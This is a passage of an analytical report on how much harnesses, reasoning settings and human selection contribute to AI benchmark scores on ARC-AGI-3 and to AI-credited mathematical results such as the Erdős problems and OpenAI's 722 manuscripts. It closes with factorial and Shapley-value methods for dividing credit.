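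| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

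The fairest comparison is 62.7% against 98.6%, because both runs used maximum effort. The 99.9% score is the best of six results with the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize's policy is to test with a single run, so a difference of about a point between rows means little.

Reasoning effort greatly affected Astra's score in the Standard harness but had little effect in the Provider Adapter. In the Standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with low reasoning, a result ARC Prize doesn't explain. One possible explanation is that a model with no hidden reasoning does its thinking in the visible reply, which the Standard harness keeps. With low effort, some of that thinking would be hidden and therefore lost.

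The Provider Adapter runs also cost less at every setting. On games that both harnesses solved at the same effort, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens in total. At maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize's conclusion that Astra had surpassed people in action efficiency therefore applies to Astra with its reasoning preserved.

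Dividing credit for the 98.6% between Astra and the Provider Adapter would require scores for a weaker model in both harnesses, but the table covers only one model. Memory alone isn't enough to produce a near-perfect score, since Sol had much the same two settings in July and reached only 38.3% on the public games.

The comparison that spread after the launch put Astra's 99.9% next to Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness, and acknowledges that TNW's launch coverage made the same comparison. With the Standard harness, Astra scores 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, an improvement of 55 points instead of 92.

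Some later coverage was instead unfair to OpenAI. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* described the Provider Adapter as "proprietary" and inaccessible to rival developers. According to TNW, the adapter uses documented features that any developer can call and that OpenAI recommends to its customers.

### Why ARC Prize reports both

ARC Prize made the original rule because it wanted to measure the intelligence of AI systems, not the human intelligence that went into a harness for its games. It worried about harnesses designed by people who had seen the public games, and about harnesses with general strategies for this kind of game.

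The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes a harness that researchers at Duke University built around three of the public games. The harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, TR87, but left it at 0% on BP35. The paper cites these results as evidence that success on games a harness's designers have seen doesn't carry over to unseen ones. They only partly support that conclusion, because neither TR87 nor BP35 was among the three games the researchers had worked with, so the harness did carry over to one new game.

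By September, ARC Prize had decided that the two harnesses measured different things. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The Provider Adapter tests how well a model performs with the memory features its developer designed for it. ARC Prize now publishes both results with separate labels. It also said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

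This relaxed the March rule but still did not allow every harness. Noqta, a secondary source, quotes the benchmark's designer, François Chollet, as excluding harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" but permitting "general-purpose API settings available to all API users".

There is a good argument that the Provider Adapter is closer to the conditions of the human test. Participants had no code interpreter or scratch pad, but they did remember what they had been thinking one move earlier. The advantage of the Standard harness is that anyone can read what the model carried forward, while with the Provider Adapter outsiders have to trust the company about what the hidden state contains.

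The March paper predicted that the most general harness ideas would end up behind companies' own interfaces to their models. Preserved reasoning and compaction fit that prediction. But the models have only partly absorbed these functions, because software around the network still handles the storage, even if OpenAI trained its models to work with it.

### Harnesses that let the model write code

Other teams went further and gave the model tools. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which continued the Duke work, adds a log to an ordinary coding agent such as Codex or Claude Code. The log is a text file that records every grid, action and result. It can grow past 300,000 lines, and the model searches it by writing code.

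On the public games, with at most 500 actions per game, GPT-5.5 averaged 41.2% with the log and 24.0% without it. The log did not help when the model could only read files, as it then scored 23.1%. Adding text search raised the score to 27.2%, then adding Python raised it to 38.3%, and letting the model write and edit files raised it to 41.2%.

The version without a log was still Codex, with code execution and its own way of managing long conversations. GPT-5.5's official score was 0.43%, on different games. The different games are unlikely to explain much of the gap between 0.43% and 24.0%, so an ordinary coding agent probably contributed more than the log did.

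PRO-LONG's prompt is about 30 lines and does not require the model to simulate the games. On a maze game with two blocks that move together, GPT-5.5 wrote its own simulator and used it to find routes of more than 50 moves. It scored 100% in all five runs, against an average of 34.2% without the log. Another harness, WorldModeler, has a prompt of about 600 lines, with instructions to build such a simulator. WorldModeler reached 45.1% with GPT-5.5 but used 5.8 times as many tokens as PRO-LONG. The long instructions may have added a few points, but WorldModeler played each game only once, and PRO-LONG's average was uncertain by about 3.5 points either way.

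A stronger model scored much higher with PRO-LONG. Claude Fable 5, allowed up to 2,000 actions per game, averaged 97.4%, counting the better run on games the team played twice. For the average across 25 games to be that high, every game must have scored at least a third of the available points. That includes BP35, where the earlier Duke harness had not helped Opus 4.6. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that two of their models came out after the benchmark, which may have given them an advantage.

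Symbolica's *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that its agent, Arcgentica, scored an unverified 36.08% with Opus 4.6 and completed seven of the 25 public games. Arcgentica uses Symbolica's general toolkit, the Agentica SDK. A coordinating agent delegates work to four others (Explorer, Theorist, Tester and Solver), which share a store of findings. Fox and colleagues rescored the run at 39.0% under later rules, compared with 42.4% for PRO-LONG using the same model.

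In the Hacker News thread *Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3*, lairv passed on the claim by Arcgentica's makers that it wasn't specific to the benchmark. Chollet replied that it was "100% ARC-AGI-3 specific" and told readers to look at the prompts. Both sides were partly right, because the toolkit was general but the agent built with it was for these games.

Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* makes a similar claim about a commercial toolkit. Strands reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% and completed every level with its harness, and compared this to the model's official score of 30.16%. The post mentions scripts "across 25 games", which matches the public set, whereas the official score comes from the 55 semi-private games, so the comparison changes both the harness and the games. The code printed in the post also includes a special program for running the games, with tools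 and file handling taken from PRO-LONG, although Strands describes the harness as the same one developers use every day.

### When extra machinery didn't help

The ARC Prize competition tests systems on games that the systems' developers haven't seen. In its first milestone round, which ended in June 2026, the winning systems used much smaller open models. ARC Prize describes the third-place entry, "forge", as a framework that could generate several candidate actions, use an arbiter to choose between them, and prompt for safe moves when the model was unsure. Forge's best-scoring run had all of these features switched off.

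The first-place team, Tufa Labs, let its model write and run Python and reported that hand-made tools hurt its performance. Neither this result nor forge's is a controlled ablation, since ARC Prize gives no scores for the different versions and forge's best run may have been lucky. But they suggest that a more elaborate harness isn't always a larger human contribution to the score, because some of what people build makes no difference or hurts performance.

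### Four tests for a reusable harness

These cases suggest four questions to ask about a harness:

- Did its makers fix it before they saw the tasks?
- Does it run unchanged on different tasks?
- Does it help models other than the one they built it for?
- Is it free of knowledge about the tasks?

Fixing a harness in advance matters because designers can tune it to public games without writing any answers into it. forge reports that results on public games did not reliably predict the competition leaderboard. Hidden games reduce this problem, but a team can still adjust its system after seeing its leaderboard score.

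Running a harness unchanged means more if the tasks are very different. Fox and colleagues also tried PRO-LONG on NetHack, a dungeon game in which death is permanent. They kept the log across five attempts and measured progress in the best one. GPT-5.6 averaged 24.5% progress with the log and 13.5% without it. *Continual Harness* describes another harness that played Pokémon before ARC-AGI-3, but Karten finalized a new version to handle the kind of learning ARC-AGI-3 requires.

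If a harness helps several models, that is evidence that it isn't just compensating for one model's weaknesses. Symbolica's *SotA ARC-AGI-2 Results with REPL Agents* (2026) reported that Opus 4.6 scored 85.28% with the Agentica framework on public tasks from ARC-AGI-2, an earlier benchmark of static grid puzzles. The framework also raised GPT-5.2's score by 10 points and Opus 4.5's by 20.

But a harness can help many models because it contains the answers. Bedi (2026), in *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*, reports that Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 96.42% by learning from manuals that GPT-5.6 had written. Although a model wrote the manuals, the score is still weak evidence of how Gemini would do on a new game. To show why public scores don't count, ARC Prize released a harness that replays recorded human solutions and gets 100% on every public game. This harness passes two of the tests, because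 it runs unchanged on all 25 games and would work with any model, but it leaves the model nothing to do.

| Harness | Fixed before the tasks? | Unchanged across tasks? | Helps other models? | Free of task knowledge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No, its makers also made the games | Yes, on all the games | Same for every model, but offers little help | Yes |
| Provider Adapter | The features were, but OpenAI proposed them after seeing low scores | Yes, and similar features run in ChatGPT and Codex | Yes, but published gains cover only OpenAI models | Yes |
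| PRO-LONG | No | Nearly, with small changes for NetHack | Yes, models from three companies | Mostly |
| Arcgentica | The toolkit was, the agent wasn't | The toolkit was reusable, the prompts weren't | The toolkit did on ARC-AGI-2 | Disputed |
| Strands | The toolkit was, the game runner wasn't | Yes, on the public games | Only Opus 5 reported | Apparently, from the published code |
| The Duck (Tufa Labs) and forge | Yes, for the hidden games | Yes, on the hidden games | Not reported | Mostly |

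The Provider Adapter comes closest to a reusable harness. OpenAI chose its settings after seeing a low score, which counts slightly against it, but the two features OpenAI turned on were ones it already used everywhere else, so there was little room for tuning. PRO-LONG's general method also looks reusable, though its ARC-AGI-3 scores are less convincing than its design because they come from public games. For Strands, the evidence supports little more than the claim that Opus 5 scores high with a PRO-LONG-style log on games that anyone could study.

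The test for task knowledge is the hardest to apply, because knowledge comes in degrees. Telling a model to build a simulator gives it no information about any particular game, but it passes on a person's judgement that the games have fixed rules worth simulating. ARC Prize would count that as domain-specific help. On the maze game, GPT-5.5 came up with the idea of building a simulator without being told to, so it deserves more of the credit there than a model following WorldModeler's prompt would.

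Under its testing policy, ARC Prize lists outside harnesses on a separate community leaderboard, usually without verifying them. It does verify a few open-source systems, but accepts their ARC-AGI-3 scores only if the public and semi-private results are within 15 points of each other. Strands would therefore need about 85% on the semi-private games for its 99.95% public score to be accepted.

All twelve of Astra's published runs exceeded the policy's limit of $10,000 per run. The policy also describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones, whereas the March paper described the public games as easier. Sol's Standard-harness scores, 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% officially, fit the paper's description better. Until ARC Prize explains the change, nobody can convert a public score into an official one by subtracting a fixed amount. The competition avoids this problem by using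 hidden games, and ARC Prize plans to announce the competition's final results on December 4, 2026.

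## Research discoveries credited to AI in 2026

ARC Prize runs every model on the same games, so a company can't leave out the ones its model lost. Research has no fixed list of problems. People decide which open questions to try, how many attempts to pay for and which answers to publish, and somebody has to check those answers. As systems began to write whole proofs without mathematical advice, these decisions became a larger part of the human contribution.

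### Aletheia and the meaning of "open"

Aletheia is a Google DeepMind agent that writes, checks and revises proofs in ordinary language. Liu (2026) describes it in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* as built on Gemini Deep Think. DeepMind used AI to screen 700 Erdős problems listed as open in an online catalogue, and human experts then evaluated the results.

The experts' sorting greatly reduced the claim. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), the team classified 13 of the 700 problems as addressed. Eight of these already had published solutions. The other five solutions seemed new, though Liu puts the number of open problems solved at four. *From Solvers to Research* warns against reading 13 out of 700 as a success rate, because the 13 include both new proofs and solutions found in the literature, and nobody had established that all 700 problems were open.

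In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), the mathematicians Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke explain that "open" on the Erdős problems website means, roughly, that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution and failed to find one. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, an OpenAI manager, posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that GPT-5 had found existing papers that Thomas Bloom, who runs the website, had missed. Without expert review, DeepMind could have made the same mistake with eight of its 13 problems.

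Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) write in *FrontierMath Erdős* that many of the Erdős problems solved by AI were obscure and needed only straightforward changes to well-known techniques. AlphaProof Nexus proved nine formal statements belonging to seven problems, but Adamczewski and Bloom consider only four of those problems unambiguously resolved.

### Two solved problems or five

FrontierMath Erdős is a benchmark from Epoch AI, a research organization that measures AI progress. Bloom reviewed 652 unsolved problems and picked the ones he thought most interesting and difficult. A problem qualified if a person who solved it could publish the solution in a high-level journal. The benchmark states his selection as 68 conjectures in Lean, and a system has to prove or disprove each one.

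Bloom chose the problems for their importance and difficulty before any model had tried the set, so the selection did not help the system. AlphaEvolve's users, by contrast, mostly chose problems that suited its search. People still had to make sure Bloom's problems were stated exactly. Contributors to an existing library had already translated 50 of the conjectures into exact statements, and Bloom reviewed automatic translations of the other 18.

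Each model got one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. It worked without human guidance in a published harness with mathematical software and an offline collection of papers. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none.

The team then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and variations in the harness. The table combines these with the benchmark run.

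| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success | In the benchmark score? |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 | Yes |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 | Yes |
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 | No |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 | No |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 | No |

Astra therefore solved two problems on the fixed protocol and five across all attempts. The benchmark run cost roughly $20,000, or $10,000 per solution. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or at least $44,000 per solution. The additional attempts extended the list by only two problems, because Astra had already disproved problem 1 during the benchmark run. Adamczewski and Bloom left it out of the score because it had cost more than $300. (Their harness had charged Astra at an older model's prices, about half the real ones, so its attempts ran past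 the intended limit.)

If the success rates in the table were exact, one well-funded attempt at each of these five problems would solve 3.2 of them on average, and three attempts at each would solve 4.3. These figures are probably too high, because the rates come from a handful of attempts and the table includes only problems that were solved at least once. An announcement listing five solved problems would not show that Astra solved problem 74 every time but problem 548 only once in three attempts.

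The team tried 56 of the harder, unsolved conjectures two to five times each, and all 172 attempts failed. If each attempt had had an independent 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would have been about 97%. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports the two sets of results separately and states twice that the five solutions are not a benchmark score.

The comparison between models supports giving Astra much of the credit for problems 74 and 126. Four other models used the same harness and failed on both problems, while Astra succeeded in all ten attempts. The harness probably contributed little beyond access to Lean and a computer, since its more elaborate features made no difference to accuracy in an earlier test on other conjectures.

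Problem 1 also shows how much work can remain after a solution is verified. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection of members has a different total. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} has this property, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured in 1931 that the largest member of a set of $n$ such numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of $2^n$. Astra's proof shows that no fixed fraction works. Lean guarantees that the proof is correct, but Bloom found it natural only after he reinterpreted it in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points. He and Adamczewski describe his expositions of the five solutions as placeholders until experts write proper papers.

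### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts produced by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

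Neither 372 out of 4,000 (9%) nor Aletheia's 13 out of 700 is a success rate. OpenAI may have left out correct answers that it found uninteresting. Some of the published results are only partial solutions, and some may be wrong.

Still, OpenAI disclosed more in October, when it gave the number of problems attempted, than in August, when it announced ten results by Astra. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* noted that OpenAI's Noam Brown had acknowledged failures on other major problems without saying how many. The August results were better checked, however, because all ten came with Lean proofs, while many of the proofs OpenAI released in October had not been checked in Lean.

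It is unclear who thought of the questions. Several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI had come up with some of them, because they were very specific or ran against expert opinion, and suggested that the model had posed them itself. OpenAI did not answer Scientific American's question about this, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The company also kept the prompts private, so outsiders can't tell whether they contained useful suggestions. If the model did find worthwhile questions on its own, it did work that people had done in every earlier case, and OpenAI has not published the evidence for its most interesting claim.

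Models can help to choose problems. In *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild*, Acuaviva and Acuaviva (2026) built an automatic pipeline that searched papers for open questions about Banach spaces, a type of vector space studied in analysis, and then tried to answer them. They also gave models harder questions that mathematicians had chosen, and all five of the paper's main results came from these. The pipeline looked for small, local questions on purpose, so this doesn't show that models choose badly, but people judged that these five problems were worth solving. People also decided which of the model's answers to promote, then checked and edited them.

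About 42% of the main results in OpenAI's collection had Lean proofs, according to Infobae. The first corrections came within a day. OpenAI revised 14 manuscripts and withdrew three others. A single sign error led to all three withdrawals, because it invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. Counting manuscripts can therefore exaggerate the number of independent failures or discoveries.

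OpenAI said an internal audit found the error, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae credits outside experts.

Outsiders had examined only a small part of the collection by the end of November. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and considered seven relevant. Only one had been formally verified. Liu reports that OSVerify, an AI checking tool he helped develop, found mistakes in 11 of the preprints. These mistakes could range from slips to fatal gaps, so the 11 results aren't necessarily false. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors that may be serious. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve.

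Some of the manuscripts are hard to check because they are hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee says a senior colleague found a paper on one of his favourite problems and told her that if he had received it as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin". Alex Townsend of Cornell thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified results first. By publishing everything together, the company left other mathematicians much of the work of separating sound results from unsound ones.

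In Liu's personal opinion, people who understand an AI-assisted proof and explain it to others contribute more to human understanding than those who used the tools to find it, and far more than those who built the tools. But someone who wants to predict whether the next model will solve a problem has more reason to care about the first two steps, finding and selecting answers.

Bylines are little help in dividing credit either. OpenAI credited the manuscripts to "OpenAI", with no human authors. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis while working with Claude. Liu reports that Alpöge released it as a Lean file of about 17 million lines with a short explanatory note. The difference in naming could reflect the companies' habits as easily as any difference in what people did. A Lean file can establish that a theorem follows from its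 definitions, but it doesn't record who had the ideas.

### Disputes over other researchers' work

A model can also benefit from the work of people outside the company that announces the discovery. A dispute about this arose in September 2026 over OpenAI's announcement of a proof that solutions of the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. The proof covers a version with an added outside force, which Liu distinguishes from the unforced version of this million-dollar Millennium Prize problem. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denied.

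OpenAI says that news of other people's work affected its choice of target. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the effort began after OpenAI researchers heard rumours that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved, and that they then set the new model to work on the remaining ones. Even without any mathematical detail, such a rumour can persuade a company that an expensive search is worth paying for. Similarly, in the AlphaEvolve experiment on Nikodym sets, knowing only how good an answer was possible had improved the system's results considerably.

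Researchers had also raised the possibility that key ideas in OpenAI's August results came from their own unpublished work. Neither Lean nor a literature search can settle such a complaint, because Lean checks only the logic and unpublished notes don't appear in the literature. The evidence would have to come from records of what the model and its users had seen.

### First Proof, where outsiders chose and judged

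In the First Proof project, mathematicians test AI on questions from their own research that they have solved but whose answers they have not published. The model's developer therefore can't pick questions that suit the model, and the model can't have seen the solutions in training.

In the first round, in February 2026, eleven mathematicians released ten questions that anyone could try. Experts judged about five of the answers from an internal OpenAI model to be correct, and a majority of assessors accepted six of Aletheia's. But nobody could independently check whether people had helped the systems, as Castelvecchi (2026) explains in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*.

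For the second round, the organizers ran four systems themselves on ten new questions and allowed no human help. Thirty mathematicians refereed the 39 submissions without knowing their source. Two or three referees judged each answer on its correctness, novelty, explanation and citations.

The best system, from ETH Zurich, solved six of the ten questions. It used an "advisory council" of chatbots from three companies to check and improve ChatGPT's answers. The University of California, Los Angeles came second with another harness built on ChatGPT. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro without a harness came third, ahead of Princeton's harness, which mainly used Gemini. The top two harnesses may therefore have helped, but the ranking doesn't isolate their effect, and with only ten questions, one lucky answer could change the order.

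The table shows how this round differed from three of the other cases.

| Case | Who chose the questions | Known number of attempts or problems | Who or what checked the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aletheia | DeepMind, from Bloom's website | 700 problems | Human experts |
| FrontierMath Erdős | Bloom, before the test | One attempt at each of 68 conjectures | Lean |
| OpenAI's manuscripts | Unclear | About 4,000 problems | Lean for about 42% of main results |
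| First Proof, second round | Mathematicians outside the AI companies | One run per system on ten questions | Thirty referees |

Human referees noticed uncredited borrowing that Lean would have missed. Several systems solved problem 2 by adapting the way people had solved a similar problem. Lauren Williams, one of the organizers, said that some answers copied phrases line by line from the earlier paper but never cited it. A correct answer to a new question could therefore still take much of its method from someone else. A verified proof in FrontierMath Erdős can likewise rearrange existing ideas without acknowledging them.

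First Proof also has weaknesses. The organizers admitted only publicly available models, which excluded Aletheia and the full version of Claude Mythos. The referees' judgements were partly subjective, and people have to repeat the refereeing for every new system. The ETH team had also collected 30 practice problems from other mathematicians, so its harness benefited from outside expertise even though nobody helped during the test.

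Posing the questions also took human work. Each contributor had already found a precise statement that was true, or at least decidable, and had a fairly short proof. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that discovering the statement of a crucial lemma is often much harder than proving it. A system that solved all ten questions would have shown that it could prove such lemmas once a mathematician had thought of them.

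## Measuring the harness's contribution

First Proof's ten questions were too few to show how much the harnesses built on ChatGPT had added. A better measurement changes only one thing and uses enough tasks to tell a real difference from luck. Forecasters may also want to know how many human hours went into a result, or whether people would have reached it without the model.

### Four scores from one model

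In a factorial design, researchers test every combination of the things they want to compare. ARC Prize's runs of GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private ARC-AGI-3 games include a small example, with two harnesses and two reasoning settings.

| | Standard | Provider Adapter | Gain from the harness |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No reasoning | 35.2 | 96.7 | 61.5 |
| Maximum reasoning | 62.7 | 98.6 | 35.9 |
| Gain from reasoning | 27.5 | 1.9 | |

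The same model produced all four scores, so this comparison separates the harness's effect from the effect of a model setting, not from the effect of the model itself. The same arithmetic would apply to a comparison of two models.

If the harness and the reasoning worked independently, the Provider Adapter would add the same number of points in both rows. The interaction measures how far they are from doing so. Writing $S_{rh}$ for the score, with $r=1$ for maximum reasoning and $h=1$ for the Provider Adapter, it is

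$$I=S_{11}-S_{10}-S_{01}+S_{00}=98.6-62.7-96.7+35.2=-25.6$$

The negative sign means that the two improvements overlap. Together they raise the score by 63.4 points, but the split depends on which is counted first, and neither order is more correct. Counting the harness first credits it with 61.5 points and reasoning with 1.9. Counting reasoning first credits it with 27.5 points and the harness with 35.9.

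The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain, averages over all the possible orders:

$$\phi_h=\frac{61.5+35.9}{2}=48.7\qquad \phi_r=\frac{27.5+1.9}{2}=14.7$$

The harness gets credit for 48.7 points of the 63.4-point gain (77%), and reasoning gets credit for 14.7 (23%). But no actual change to the system produced a gain of either size. Someone who already uses the Provider Adapter and is deciding whether to pay for maximum reasoning should expect about 2 extra points, not 15.

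The split also depends on the starting point. The harness's share is 72% when measured from low effort instead of no reasoning, and 92% when measured from high effort. The interaction depends on the scale, because a system at 96.7 has little room to improve. Maximum reasoning recovered 42% of the points Astra was missing in the Standard harness and 58% of those it was missing in the Provider Adapter. By this measure, reasoning seems to help more in the Provider Adapter, although a one-point change in one of the runs could reverse this.

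Calculating Shapley values for $n$ components requires testing $2^n$ versions of the system, so the work grows quickly as components are added. The nine human inputs in the circle-packing example would require 512 versions, many of which could not run. Astra can't play without some interface, and the interface can't play without a model, so each scores zero alone. With zero as the baseline, the Shapley value gives each of them 49.3 of the 98.6 points. Any two components that both have to be present get an equal split, so the split gives no information about either one.

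### Two models in two harnesses

ARC Prize's comparison covers only Astra, but Zhang and colleagues cite scores for two models in two harnesses on SWE-bench Verified Mini, a set of software tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-Agent and 34% in HAL Generalist. GPT-5, at medium reasoning effort, scored 46% and 12%. Switching harnesses changed the score by 34 points for both models, and switching models changed it by 22 points in both harnesses. The division of credit therefore doesn't depend on whether the model or the harness is changed first.

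An exact zero is partly luck, because the benchmark has only 50 tasks, each worth two points. It also doesn't hold for a third model, o4-mini, which lost nearly 48 points when it was moved from SWE-Agent to HAL Generalist.

### Larger grids

With more models and harnesses, researchers usually divide up the variation in the scores. *MedicalHarness* ran five open-weight models in five harnesses on 107 tasks, three times each, for a total of 8,025 attempts. It writes each average score as

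$$y_{mh\sigma}=\mu+\alpha_m+\beta_h+\gamma_{mh}+\varepsilon_{mh\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_m$ is how far model $m$ is above or below it, and $\beta_h$ is the same for harness $h$. The interaction $\gamma_{mh}$ is positive when a harness suits a particular model unusually well, and $\varepsilon$ is the variation between repeated runs. Squaring and adding up each kind of deviation gives its share of the total variance. The model accounted for 58%, the harness for 12%, the interaction for 12% and repeated runs for 18%.

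For clinical calculations and questions about long patient histories, the harnesses differed mostly in how often they delivered an answer. For a given model, the share of attempts that ended with an answer varied by up to 54 percentage points between harnesses. On the questions that every harness answered, scores usually varied by only 2 to 6 points.

Other studies have found both smaller and larger harness effects. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, ran eight models on 54 benchmarks, testing each model in a general harness and in one from its developer. After adjusting for benchmark difficulty, they found a range of 0.451 across models and 0.087 across harnesses, on a scale from 0 to 1. But in *SpatialBench* (2025), a test of biological data analysis, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 61.7% in one harness, 48.1% in another and 38.4% in a third.

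These results are compatible because each depends on which models and harnesses the researchers compared. Shi and colleagues' models ranged from the very small GPT-5-nano to Claude Opus 4.6, while their four harnesses were all capable general-purpose agents. If they had tested only the strongest models, the range across models would have been narrower. In *MedicalHarness*, changing the harness caused 0.64 times as much variance as changing the model on questions about patient histories when all five models were included, but 1.45 times as much with only the three main models. The same experiment can therefore suggest that the model matters more or that the harness does, depending on which models are included.

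The best harness for one model may be a poor choice for another. *SciWorkBench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific work, ran four models in both Claude Code and Codex and found that neither harness was consistently better.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimates how well rankings would hold up under new conditions, on a scale where 1 is perfectly reliable. Across 22 benchmarks, rankings of complete systems scored between 0.94 and 0.99, while rankings of the models inside them scored between 0.15 and 0.84. A leaderboard that reliably ranks systems can therefore be nearly useless for ranking the models inside them.

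More tasks do little to fix this. With unlimited tasks and $n_a$ harnesses, the reliability of a model ranking is

$$R=\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2+\sigma_{MA}^2/n_a}$$

where $\sigma_M^2$ is the variance from lasting differences between models and $\sigma_{MA}^2$ is the variance from some models suiting some harnesses. If the two are equal, testing in two harnesses gives a reliability of 0.67 however many tasks there are, and testing in ten gives 0.91. Nine of the benchmarks came from a leaderboard that had used only two or three harnesses for each. Hardy and colleagues estimate that unlimited tasks would raise the reliability of its model rankings by at most about 0.1.

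### Removing one component at a time

Swapping whole harnesses doesn't show which part made the difference, so *MedicalHarness* also tested a simple harness with three features that the researchers could switch off separately. One feature summarized old messages when the conversation grew too long. Without it, Qwen3.6's score on browser tasks fell from 0.44 to about 0.05, because the conversation overflowed in 67 of 72 attempts. Removing another feature, which kept a plan in view, lowered GPT-OSS-120B's score on the same tasks by 0.18 but didn't change Qwen3.6's.

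The summaries mattered so much partly because the researchers had lowered the limit on how much text the models could take in. In the commercial harnesses, with the models' normal limits, summarizing happened in only 2–5% of attempts, so switching it off would have had little effect. Summarizing can even be harmful. *Beyond the Model* (2026) tested harness components on software tasks and found that compressing the conversation lowered both models' scores when they had to write whole code repositories.

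Removing components one at a time can also give misleading totals. Suppose a harness keeps a summary and a log, and the system scores 80 with either or both but only 40 with neither. Removing just one of them doesn't change the score, so both look useless even though together they add 40 points. If the system instead needed both to score above 40, removing either one would lower the score by 40 points, and the two losses would add up to twice the real gain. The Shapley value gives each component 20 points in both cases, which adds up to the correct total but doesn't show whether the components can substitute for each other or are both necessary.

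### Counting human work

An ablation shows how much a component affects the score, but not how much work it took people to build. If $F$ is the number of hours people spend once on a reusable system, $v$ the number they spend on each problem, and $N$ the number of problems, the human work per problem is

$$E(N)=\frac{F}{N}+v$$

Suppose a team spends 2,000 hours on a search system and then five hours preparing each problem. If it tries only one problem, that problem takes 2,005 hours. Over 67 problems, the number in the largest AlphaEvolve study, the average is about 35 hours per problem, and over 1,000 problems it is 7. A second team with no general system spends 40 hours on each problem. The first team's approach takes less work overall from the 58th problem onwards.

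For a forecast, $v$ matters most, because the work per problem can never fall below it. The share of $F$ that belongs to any one discovery is harder to settle, because it keeps falling as people reuse the system. A discovery that seemed to take 2,005 hours when it was announced might seem to have taken 7 a few years later.

Someone also has to decide which hours of human work count. AlphaProof relied on a mathematical library that volunteers had built over years for other purposes. Counting all their work would make almost any result look like a human achievement, but ignoring it would leave out something AlphaProof needed. Work on abandoned approaches raises a similar problem, because people often learn from it what to try next.

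Hours are hard to check afterwards, so researchers sometimes use measures that outsiders can read from the code. Gideoni and colleagues count settings and code length. ShinkaEvolve has tens of settings of its own, their sequential sampling method has three, and independent sampling has none. The two sampling methods each fit in a single Python file. These counts help compare the complexity of search loops, but they measure human contribution poorly, especially now that models write much of the code.

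Line counts can be a misleading measure of how much a hint helped. The brief hint about Nikodym sets transformed AlphaEvolve's result, while WorldModeler's 600-line prompt may have added only a few points on ARC-AGI-3. A fair account of hints would therefore record what each one revealed and, where possible, the result without it.

The compute-equivalent gain, a measure from 2023, uses training compute as the unit instead of human work. If a prompt or tool improves a model's score as much as training with five times the compute would have, the gain is 5. This puts very different improvements on one scale, but it requires a series of similar models trained with different amounts of compute. It also doesn't measure whether people have to repeat the work for the next problem.

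### What would have happened otherwise

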